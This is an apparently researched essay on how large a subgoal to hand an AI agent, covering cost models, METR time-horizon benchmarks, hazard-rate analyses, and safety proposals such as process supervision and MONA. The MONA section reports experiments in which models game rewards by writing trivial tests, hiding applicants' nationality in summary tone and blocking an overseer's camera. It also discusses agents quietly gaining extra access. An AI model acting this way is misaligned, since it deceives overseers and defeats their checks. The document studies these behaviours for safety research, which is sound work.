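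METR (2026) adds that as agents improve, their remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more human work to fix. Doubling the time horizon would then save less than the model predicts.

Failures can also cluster in time. Young noticed that computer crashes followed one another because people wrongly thought they had fixed the cause. *Cadence* (2026) tested how often an AI monitor should inspect a coding agent and give it advice. Runs already in trouble solved the problem 23.9% of the time with inspections every 3 steps, but only 14.2% of the time with inspections every 15. Healthy runs succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval. A person's checks might have a different effect, but the result suggests that subgoals should get smaller when a run starts to go wrong.

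*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models this kind of adjustment. In its model, each incident makes further incidents more likely, and every handover between person and AI has a cost. Keeping a person involved throughout gave the best results at the highest cost, full autonomy gave the worst results at the lowest cost, and a policy that switched between them fell in the middle. A high handover cost discourages frequent switching, so the owner might let a run with minor problems continue.

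### Economic models of task chains

The closest published model is in an economics paper, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), which divides production into a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have an AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several adjacent steps as a chain, with the person checking only the last one. If the chain fails, the AI tries again from the start. The expected human time is the time for one round of prompting and checking, divided by the product of the steps' success rates. If each step follows Ord's curve, that product is 2^(−g/h), and the formula becomes the cost model with r = 0.

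These steps can differ in difficulty, unlike the equal hours of the cost model, so giving the AI a step it usually gets wrong can save human time. In one example, the AI succeeds at three steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two by hand and give the AI only the third, for a total of 35.4 units of human time. But having the AI do all three in a chain takes only 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units, because the person spends 4 units on each attempt and never checks the first two steps. Stopping for a person to do the second step would take more human time than the extra attempts.

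The order of the steps also matters. Another example has two steps that suit the AI fairly well and two that don't. If they alternate, the plan that needs the least human time uses no AI and takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are side by side, the AI can do both under a single check, and the total falls to about 24. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes such chaining as a way to reduce the coordination needed. The best subgoal size grows smoothly with the horizon in the cost model, but in a real project with uneven steps it would tend to jump when the agent becomes good enough to get past a difficult one.

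Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with their model in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. People give AI adjacent steps more often than would happen by chance, and a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbors do. Most occupations have no record of the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model put the tasks in order. They found similar results for business processes that practitioners had put in order. The data can't show whether people chain steps to reduce checking, since adjacent steps may suit AI for the same reasons.

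The two models differ mainly in how they treat review. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI only wrote it or also ran the analysis behind it. They note that chains would still be worthwhile if each step added a little checking, as long as that took less effort than handling the step separately. But in the cost model, even a small r means that the best subgoal size eventually grows with the square root of the horizon instead of in proportion to it. Their assumption fits a clinic owner who tries the finished booking form and accepts it if it works. An owner who also wants to know how the form stores patient records has to look at the earlier steps, which takes longer when there are more of them.

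## The safety argument for small subgoals and its objections

The cost model counts only the human time that delegated work takes. AI safety researchers have a separate reason to favor small subgoals, and it could justify smaller pieces than the cheapest ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. A harmful long-range plan, such as gradually gaining access to systems the work doesn't need, pays off only after many steps.
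2. An AI system is likely to form such plans only if it optimizes over a span long enough to include the payoff.
3. If people set each subgoal and judge each step separately, the system gains little by preparing for later steps.
4. People who set the subgoals can see where the work is heading and change its direction.

Suppose an agent is asked to build a clinic's whole website, and on the first day it gives itself an administrator account to speed up later work. The owner may never notice the account if they judge only the finished site. Asking for one function at a time gives them a better chance of noticing an account that the function doesn't need, and an agent that cares only about the current function has no reason to create one.

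Whether an agent cares only about the current function depends on its training, which the owner doesn't control. The best-developed versions of the argument are mainly proposals for building AI systems and don't automatically apply to someone giving small tasks to a finished model.

### Process supervision

Process supervision means judging an AI system on each step it takes rather than on the final outcome. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argued for it in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* while at Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant. They compared it to how engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though nobody had seen a very similar telescope succeed.

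Their main example is a literature review. Someone who wonders whether to take iron supplements might clarify the question, search for papers, keep only relevant trials with a low risk of bias, and summarize their findings. A person can judge each step without knowing whether the final answer is correct. An AI system could learn the steps from human demonstrations and feedback. It could even learn to divide up the task, since people can judge that step too.

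Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this to help with work such as forecasting several decades ahead, where nobody can wait for the outcome. They also see a safety benefit, because a system that gets no reward for outcomes has no outcome measure to manipulate. Limiting the hidden computation in each component makes it easier to know what the component is doing. But they admit that developers could almost always raise a given score by training the whole system on it, and that the separate steps would then stop making sense by themselves.

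OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses "process supervision" more narrowly, to mean feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that models performed better with this feedback than with feedback on final answers, and argued that it also trains them to reason in ways people endorse. The performance advantage may not be fundamental. According to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie showed that under standard statistical assumptions, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from steps. A commenter on the Ought post suggested that scarce human supervision might be better spent on specifying the outcome. These points weaken the case for process supervision as a way to get better results, but they matter less for safety, where the worry is that the outcome measure itself is wrong.

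### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that very advanced AI could be many services rather than a single agent with its own goals. One service might translate text, another might run experiments in a particular laboratory, and others would develop new services when people wanted them. Together, these comprehensive AI services could do anything a general agent could. Drexler expected each task to have limits on its purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. Goals such as acquiring more resources or avoiding shutdown would help with almost any open-ended aim, but they do little to help a system complete a task limited in these ways.

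The limits apply to the system's task, not its knowledge. A translation system may know a lot of chemistry and history, which helps it translate without giving it any other job. Drexler also suggested training models on news, fiction, law and other texts to predict what people would approve of. A service could then ask a person for advice when it expected an action to concern people but was unsure whether they would approve.

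Under Drexler's proposal, a task can be large if it has clear limits. He thought AI could safely use broad knowledge in tasks ranging from driving cars to engineering a city's transportation system, but he saw enormous risks in an AI-run corporation that maximized profit without constraints. By this standard, the 40-hour task of building the clinic's website could be safer than a ten-minute task of raising the clinic's income by any available means. The proposal therefore supports limits on what an agent may do more directly than it supports short subgoals.

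*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared before general-purpose language models became the basis of most AI products. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that it neglected these "foundation models", which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A clinic's booking assistant and an agent that works alone for a week may now be the same model with different instructions, so an assistant with a narrow task may still have had broad training.

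### MONA

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a change to reinforcement learning, the training method in which an AI system learns from rewards for its actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025) to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward through a combination of steps that its designers wouldn't want. At least two of the steps are necessary to get that reward.

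Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in state s to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and V is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. V gives the agent a reason to set up later rewards. MONA replaces it with an overseer's approval, A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, but must not base the approval on what happened afterward. The agent can still learn to take steps that help only much later, as long as the overseer expects them to. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this method removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make the current step look better to the overseer than it is.

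The MONA paper compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three test environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests and poor code that passed them. The MONA model got lower rewards in training, but its code did better on tests that neither model had seen.

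In the second environment, a model summarized each loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with the same finances, it warned of very little disposable income. The MONA model didn't learn to do this and scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.

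The monitor that penalized mentions of nationality had little effect on this result. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the ordinary model still hid the information, probably because it already tended not to state it openly. The experiment shows that training can produce hidden messages between steps, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

The third environment was a grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the round when it saw a box fall in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. When trained to look many steps ahead, the agent learned to block the camera. When trained to look one step ahead with accurate forecasts, it pushed in a single box. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, the agent needed to look further ahead to do well, but they could still find a horizon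 at which it did the task properly without blocking the camera.

Judging by the grid, the best step size depends on the overseer as well as the agent. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately and in which the agent couldn't do unacceptable damage. That step could be long for a weak agent but might have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one. One of the researchers suggested that a step in computer use might contain about a hundred clicks. A longer time horizon makes larger subgoals worthwhile in the cost model, but in the safety argument it justifies them only if people also get better at evaluating the work.

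Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied what happens when the overseer is a trained model. Heath first confirmed from the original team's data that a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never did and performed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the exact forecasts with a model that had learned from examples to predict intended behavior and hacking. The best agent trained this way also never hacked, but it performed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

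Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, since the pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps and the original had about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

### A short task and a short-sighted model

The most important objection for anyone using a finished model is that a short task doesn't make the model short-sighted. A model given only a little work can still care about what happens after the current step, while a short-sighted model cares only about that step. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, illustrates how strange this would be in a person with an employee who believes, each time they write an email, that the world will end when they press Send and that their boss will then judge the email. Even a lazy employee who expects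 to see the boss next week is not short-sighted in this sense.

If developers trained a model by rewarding it for the final results of week-long projects, it may have learned to prepare for later steps. Asking it for a three-minute change to the clinic's calendar doesn't undo that training. The small task does limit what the model can do before the owner checks again, and the owner chooses the next task. But an agent that works on the same code every day could leave something there for its own later use, and an orchestrator could combine many short tasks into a long plan.

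A model trained with MONA could also receive a long task, such as building a whole website. It might plan the site in ways its overseers would have approved, much as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent page. So people can infer from the size of a task how much an agent can do between instructions, but not how far ahead it plans.

Byrnes doubts that judging single steps would produce a short-sighted model. He examines Holden Karnofsky's version of process supervision, in which the AI thinks in isolation and then proposes an action. Karnofsky is a writer on AI risk. People check some proposals before anyone carries them out, and training changes only the thinking since the previous proposal. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid rewarding small, unnoticed attempts to gain power.

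But the thinking might last for hours, and training would still reward the AI for planning well and predicting what the auditor wants. Auditors care about the future, so an AI that also cares about the future may do well in audits. In an unfamiliar situation, its goals could differ from the auditors', and a single action might be enough to cause serious harm. Byrnes worries much less if each step contains little hidden thinking, but he doubts that such an AI could do much useful work.

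Karnofsky replied that an AI is noticeably less likely to acquire dangerous goals in this way than by being rewarded for unintended outcomes. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, accept that their method offers no guarantee, because it removes an incentive for long-range reward hacking but a model might still have long-range goals for other reasons. Byrnes also says that his argument assumes future AI will learn somewhat like the human brain, and may not apply to language models. Current agents learn from human text and then, increasingly, from reinforcement learning over many steps, which may make his concern more relevant.

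### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Even a short-sighted agent could produce something that nobody would approve as a whole. On the clinic website, one function might store each doctor's specialty, another might add appointment details to calendar invitations, and a third might send invitations to any address a patient provides. Each function seems reasonable, but together they could reveal a patient's visit to a psychiatrist to their employer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that each step toward a serious reward hack might look like the best option to people.

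They reply that an overseer has fewer possibilities to consider when judging one action than a long sequence, and that one action usually has less effect on the world. The overseer can also look at the earlier steps, and should ask where an action leads as well as whether it is harmless by itself. MONA doesn't reward the agent for searching for dangerous combinations of actions, so these would have to arise by accident or from goals the agent already had.

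This is a good reply to deliberate reward hacking but a weaker one to accidents like the calendar invitations. An owner who reviews 80 functions separately might miss a problem that would be obvious in the finished website. Testing the whole website before patients use it would help, and is compatible with MONA if developers don't use the results as training rewards.

Using outcomes in training can bring the hacking back. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its summary so that the fixed copy would use it.

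### Overseers who have to forecast

Approval is useful only if the overseer can tell which steps will help. Byrnes imagines that an AI designing an airplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to treat its steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the design can't easily tell whether this is a good question. The auditor also has to prefer it to thousands of similar questions, because the AI is trying to please the auditor rather than finish the airplane. In the worst case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project.

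Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI says it is unsure about laser safety rules and asks to buy the official standard for $225. It may already know the rules and ask anyway, because training rewards requests that seem informative to the auditor, even if the AI doesn't need the information.

Farquhar and colleagues respond that evaluating a plan is usually easier than making one. The overseer can ask the agent for an explanation, use other AI systems or commission a research project, and can spend much longer on a step in training than would be practical in everyday use. But an agent that explains its proposals has more opportunity to mislead, and forecasters might predict a high reward without noticing that it comes from a hack.

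Some mistakes are also easy to correct. In a discussion of the method, one of the researchers gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. Its overseer wrongly approves a click on "Menu", but at the next step can approve going back, and then a click on "Book". The agent wastes a little time but still books the table. This works when a mistake shows up quickly, which is less likely for a poor choice early in an airplane's design.

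The experiments don't settle how well people could forecast over a long project. The two language-model environments had only two steps, and in the grid the researchers calculated the forecasts from a known good policy. But judging outcomes also gets harder as tasks grow, because an overseer who waits for the outcome of a week's work has to judge all of it at once.

### Plans that people would not have found

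In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, Move 37 of their second game, that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An agent whose overseer had to approve each move in advance would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues use this example to show what MONA gives up. Byrnes thinks the loss could be much greater for advanced AI, perhaps so great that a system under process supervision couldn't do anything significant.

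The defenders accept the loss to avoid harmful plans that people don't understand. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When a reward only approximates what people want, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. An agent trained with MONA could still work faster and on a larger scale than people, and it could suggest new ideas if it can explain why they should work.

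How much this reduces performance depends on how well people can check outcomes. In the programming experiment, where the measured outcome was unreliable, MONA produced better code than ordinary training. When tests are trustworthy, requiring approval at each step might exclude good solutions while adding little safety. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak and too limited in their uses to justify its drawbacks. They recommended more monitoring first, and expected MONA to become worthwhile when agents could hide reward hacking from the people checking them.

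## Benchmark tests of success against task length

The choice of subgoal size depends on how often an agent succeeds at tasks of a given length, whether the aim is to save human time or to keep people in charge of planning. METR publishes the best-known measurements. It gives people and AI agents the same tasks, then compares the agents' success rates with the time the people needed. Success falls as tasks get longer, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. An agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, is therefore a poor guide to any single task.

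### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled contractors to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and usually collects about four attempts at each. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian explain in their reanalysis that METR had no valid set of human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

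The agents generally get the same instructions and tools as the people. METR runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on running time and on how much text the model can process. Software and staff flag runs that may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and several people review those runs before METR counts the results.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

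ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent generally has a higher α, and β measures how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(1.39/β) times as long as the 80% horizon. When success falls slowly with length, β is small and the two horizons are far apart.

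### Growth from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Using 170 tasks, they found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fit these horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks and dropped 15. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, while the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs.

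Models soon became too good for the new suite as well. Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With so few tasks left that the model couldn't do, METR had little data for estimating the task length at which the model's success rate dropped to half. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

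The November 20 update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that would take people far longer. At its doubling time of about 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the current horizon of a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is uncertain.

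### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if the time people take on each task were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of the average, raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded.

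A systematic error would matter more. If the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. If the estimate were 12 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, because an error that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor. But METR may have had stronger contractors on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short compared with short ones. ErnestScribbler says this could change the doubling time and has asked METR for the data to test it. For now, the evidence that horizons are growing quickly is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon length.

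### What a higher success rate costs

Many users would want better than the even chance of success at a 50% horizon, so the subgoals they could delegate would be much smaller. METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 14.5 hours. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The corrected 80% horizon is about 1 hour and 10 minutes.

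An owner who accepts that half the attempts will fail could therefore hand this model the 40-hour clinic website in four pieces, while one who wants four in five attempts to succeed would need at least 35 pieces. The two horizons also determine the rest of the curve, giving a β of about 0.41, so the odds of success fall by about a third each time a task doubles in length. The table applies this curve to the four ways of dividing the website, as if its parts resembled METR's tasks.

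| Piece handed over | Predicted success | Expected failures on the first attempt | Human work in the failed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute command | 96% | 30 of 800 | 1.5 hours |
| Half-hour function | 87% | 10.5 of 80 | 5 hours |
| One-day feature | 56% | 2.2 of 5 | 18 hours |
| Whole website | 33% | 0.7 of 1 | 27 hours |

The cost model assumes a constant hazard rate, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of almost four hours, more than three times METR's figure. METR's curve falls earlier and then more gently. However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that such curves can't be used to determine how the risk of failure changes during a task, but repeated runs can.

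Extending the curve gives pieces of about 18 minutes at 90% success and about 20 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is too far from most of the data to take seriously. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR has found very similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the tenfold gap between them for Opus 4.6 equals about a year of progress. An owner who insists on 80% success would then wait about a year longer to hand over one-day features than an owner who accepts 50%. The better threshold depends on how easily the owner can notice a failure and try again.

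### Work that requires judgment

METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can check. The November update adds open-ended tasks without this kind of quick feedback. In one, models designed evaluations for METR, and none was good enough to use. But according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model scored "clearly below the bar". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

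How developers train models may explain much of the difference. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check solutions, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Choosing a new research direction has both problems. METR still has too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

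A short task can therefore be worse to delegate than a long one. The clinic's owner might need only an hour to decide how long a standard appointment should be, but would need months of data on waiting times and missed appointments to tell whether the decision was good. An agent's record on one-hour programming tasks is weak evidence that it would make this decision well. The email reminders take a day to build, but a test can show within minutes whether the right patients get the right message.

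Even in programming, results depend on who or what does the scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Figures from real work are also lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

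### How well length predicts difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks hardly get harder for AI systems, by using item response theory. This method comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. In their version, each AI system has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between the two. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian allow the relationship to be curved.

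Their model was better than a version of METR's curve at predicting results on unseen tasks, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from older systems, whose horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall in or near the flat stretch. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch hardly changes estimates of how long a task those systems can do. Each system's estimated ability, after rescaling, was also almost identical to its METR horizon. METR's chart therefore seems to track AI progress well, even where it converts ability into minutes inaccurately.

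The flat stretch matters more to someone choosing between small pieces of work. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes differ a good deal in difficulty, but length explains little of the difference. A five-minute change to the clinic's calendar could easily be harder for an agent than a function that takes half an hour to write, perhaps because the change depends on an odd holiday rule that isn't in the code.

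Human time predicts success well over METR's whole suite, but much less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relationship for tasks that involve understanding video, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship may not continue beyond the longest tasks they studied, which take about 30 hours. Difficulty could flatten out again or rise more steeply, so results on week-long tasks may be a poor guide to results on month-long ones.

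Cotra has a separate reason to doubt the measure for very long tasks. People can usually divide a project that would take one person months into parts and work on several at once, so few such projects are a single task of that length. She mentions a colleague's suggestion to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, the clinic website would count as less than 40 hours if one programmer could build the booking form while another built the administration page.

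Agents can also handle much longer tasks when the tasks are precisely specified. By March 2026, they had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and had moved a large game to a new platform. These jobs would take people weeks or months. The agents did them imperfectly, but better than a 12-hour horizon would suggest. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks like these.

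### Tasks an agent always or never solves

A 50% success rate at a certain task length could mean that an agent has an even chance at every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR's results are somewhere in between. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

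Across METR's data, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would be about 60% if repeated runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on a task's length. Even then, runs would often agree because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given agent. The higher observed figure means that something other than length makes certain tasks reliably easy or hard for a particular agent.

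This weakens the case for trying again. Suppose the owner's tasks divide into the same thirds as GPT-5's, and the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. A first attempt then has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the task is more likely to be one the agent can never do, so the chance falls to 17% on the second attempt and 10% on the third. However many attempts the owner pays for, a third of the tasks will remain unfinished. If every attempt had a 50% chance, as in the cost model at the 50% horizon, three attempts would complete almost 90% of them.

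A success is equally informative. After one success, the chance that the agent would succeed again on the same task rises from 50% to 83%, and after two it rises to 90%. An owner who wants a similar report every month can therefore learn more from the first few reports than from the length of the task. METR repeats exactly the same task from the same starting point, whereas next month's report will be a little different. But tasks in the same family tend to have similar results, so earlier reports should still be useful evidence.

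Nobody has such a record for a task that comes up only once, such as moving all the patient accounts to a new database. From the task's length, the owner can tell roughly how often agents succeed at programming tasks of that size, but not whether the agent would always or never get this one right. The owner could have the agent try the move on a copy of the data first, and check the result before letting it change the real accounts.

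## Why success falls as tasks get longer

A task with many steps gives an agent many chances to fail. If every step has to be right and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes about 90% of them.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a task an agent can handle. If it gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it completes with probability s is

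ln s / ln p

An agent with 90% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. With 99% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and with 99.9%, about 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of accuracy, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. A model that seems to be barely improving on short questions may therefore be improving quickly on long tasks.

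The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents don't quite fit either assumption, and how they differ determines whether splitting a task helps.

### A constant hazard rate

Ord's constant-hazard model, which the cost model borrows, applies compounding to minutes of human work instead of steps, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, because an agent that gets through one stretch of work 80% of the time gets through three in a row 51% of the time. It also predicts that the 99% horizon is a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.

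If the hazard rate is constant, dividing a task doesn't by itself change the risk of failure. A 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks that all have to succeed.

People did better on METR's long tasks than this model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. That implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the average might combine people of different ability.

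### Whether the hazard falls during a task

In early 2026, a new analysis of METR's data replaced Ord's curve with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change. With a 50% horizon of h, the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard stays constant throughout the task. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, the hazard rises. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes from these estimates that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. The table compares the three curves.

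| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Newer models had longer time horizons but about the same k, the Weibull curve's shape parameter. The Weibull curve fits slightly worse than METR's own, and the two differ greatly at high success rates. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time) only a twentieth as long as METR's, so Ord considers horizons at high success rates deeply uncertain.

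A hazard that falls during a task would be a reason not to split the task, since every new piece would start at the riskiest point. For example, an agent might complete a 16-hour task half the time. If it does the work as four separate four-hour tasks and nobody catches any failures, the chance that all four succeed is 30% with a falling hazard (k = 0.6), 50% with a constant hazard, and 84% with a rising hazard (k = 2).

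But Ruiqi Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't show which of these is right. The curve compares one-hour tasks with two-hour tasks, not the first and second hours of the same task. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

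Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao shows that a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 across tasks is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within individual tasks, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

### What repeated runs can show

Running the same task twice provides some of the missing information. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 53% of the one-hour tasks, which matches its success rate on two-hour tasks because, with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rose during a task, the second hour would be riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs would both succeed more often than one two-hour run. If the hazard fell, they would both succeed less often than one two-hour run.

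Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. On METR's original 170 tasks, runs started at different times pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models tested, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The evidence from the newer 228-task suite is weaker. Only five of the ten leading models tested on it had enough runs started at different times, and those runs pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks on which METR had timed people, the results did not point to a rising hazard for any of the ten.

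These results depend on several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task are independent, at least if METR started them at different times.
- Short and long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones, and differences in the type of task don't distort the comparison.
- METR's choice of which tasks to repeat and which runs to exclude didn't depend on the results in a way that biases the test.
- Success across tasks follows METR's logistic curve.
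- The first hour of a long task is like a one-hour task.

The data can't confirm any of them. The last matters especially to someone deciding whether to split up a task. Without it, the results might only mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. The test also depends on how often repeated runs agree. An agent that always solved some tasks and never solved others would seem to have a steeply rising hazard, and METR's agents partly fit that description.

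*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) provides evidence against the last assumption. One of the models tested, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. The beginning of a long task may therefore be harder than the beginning of a short one, although the first part may also have been longer. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao recommends testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths.

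### Experiments that vary length or count steps

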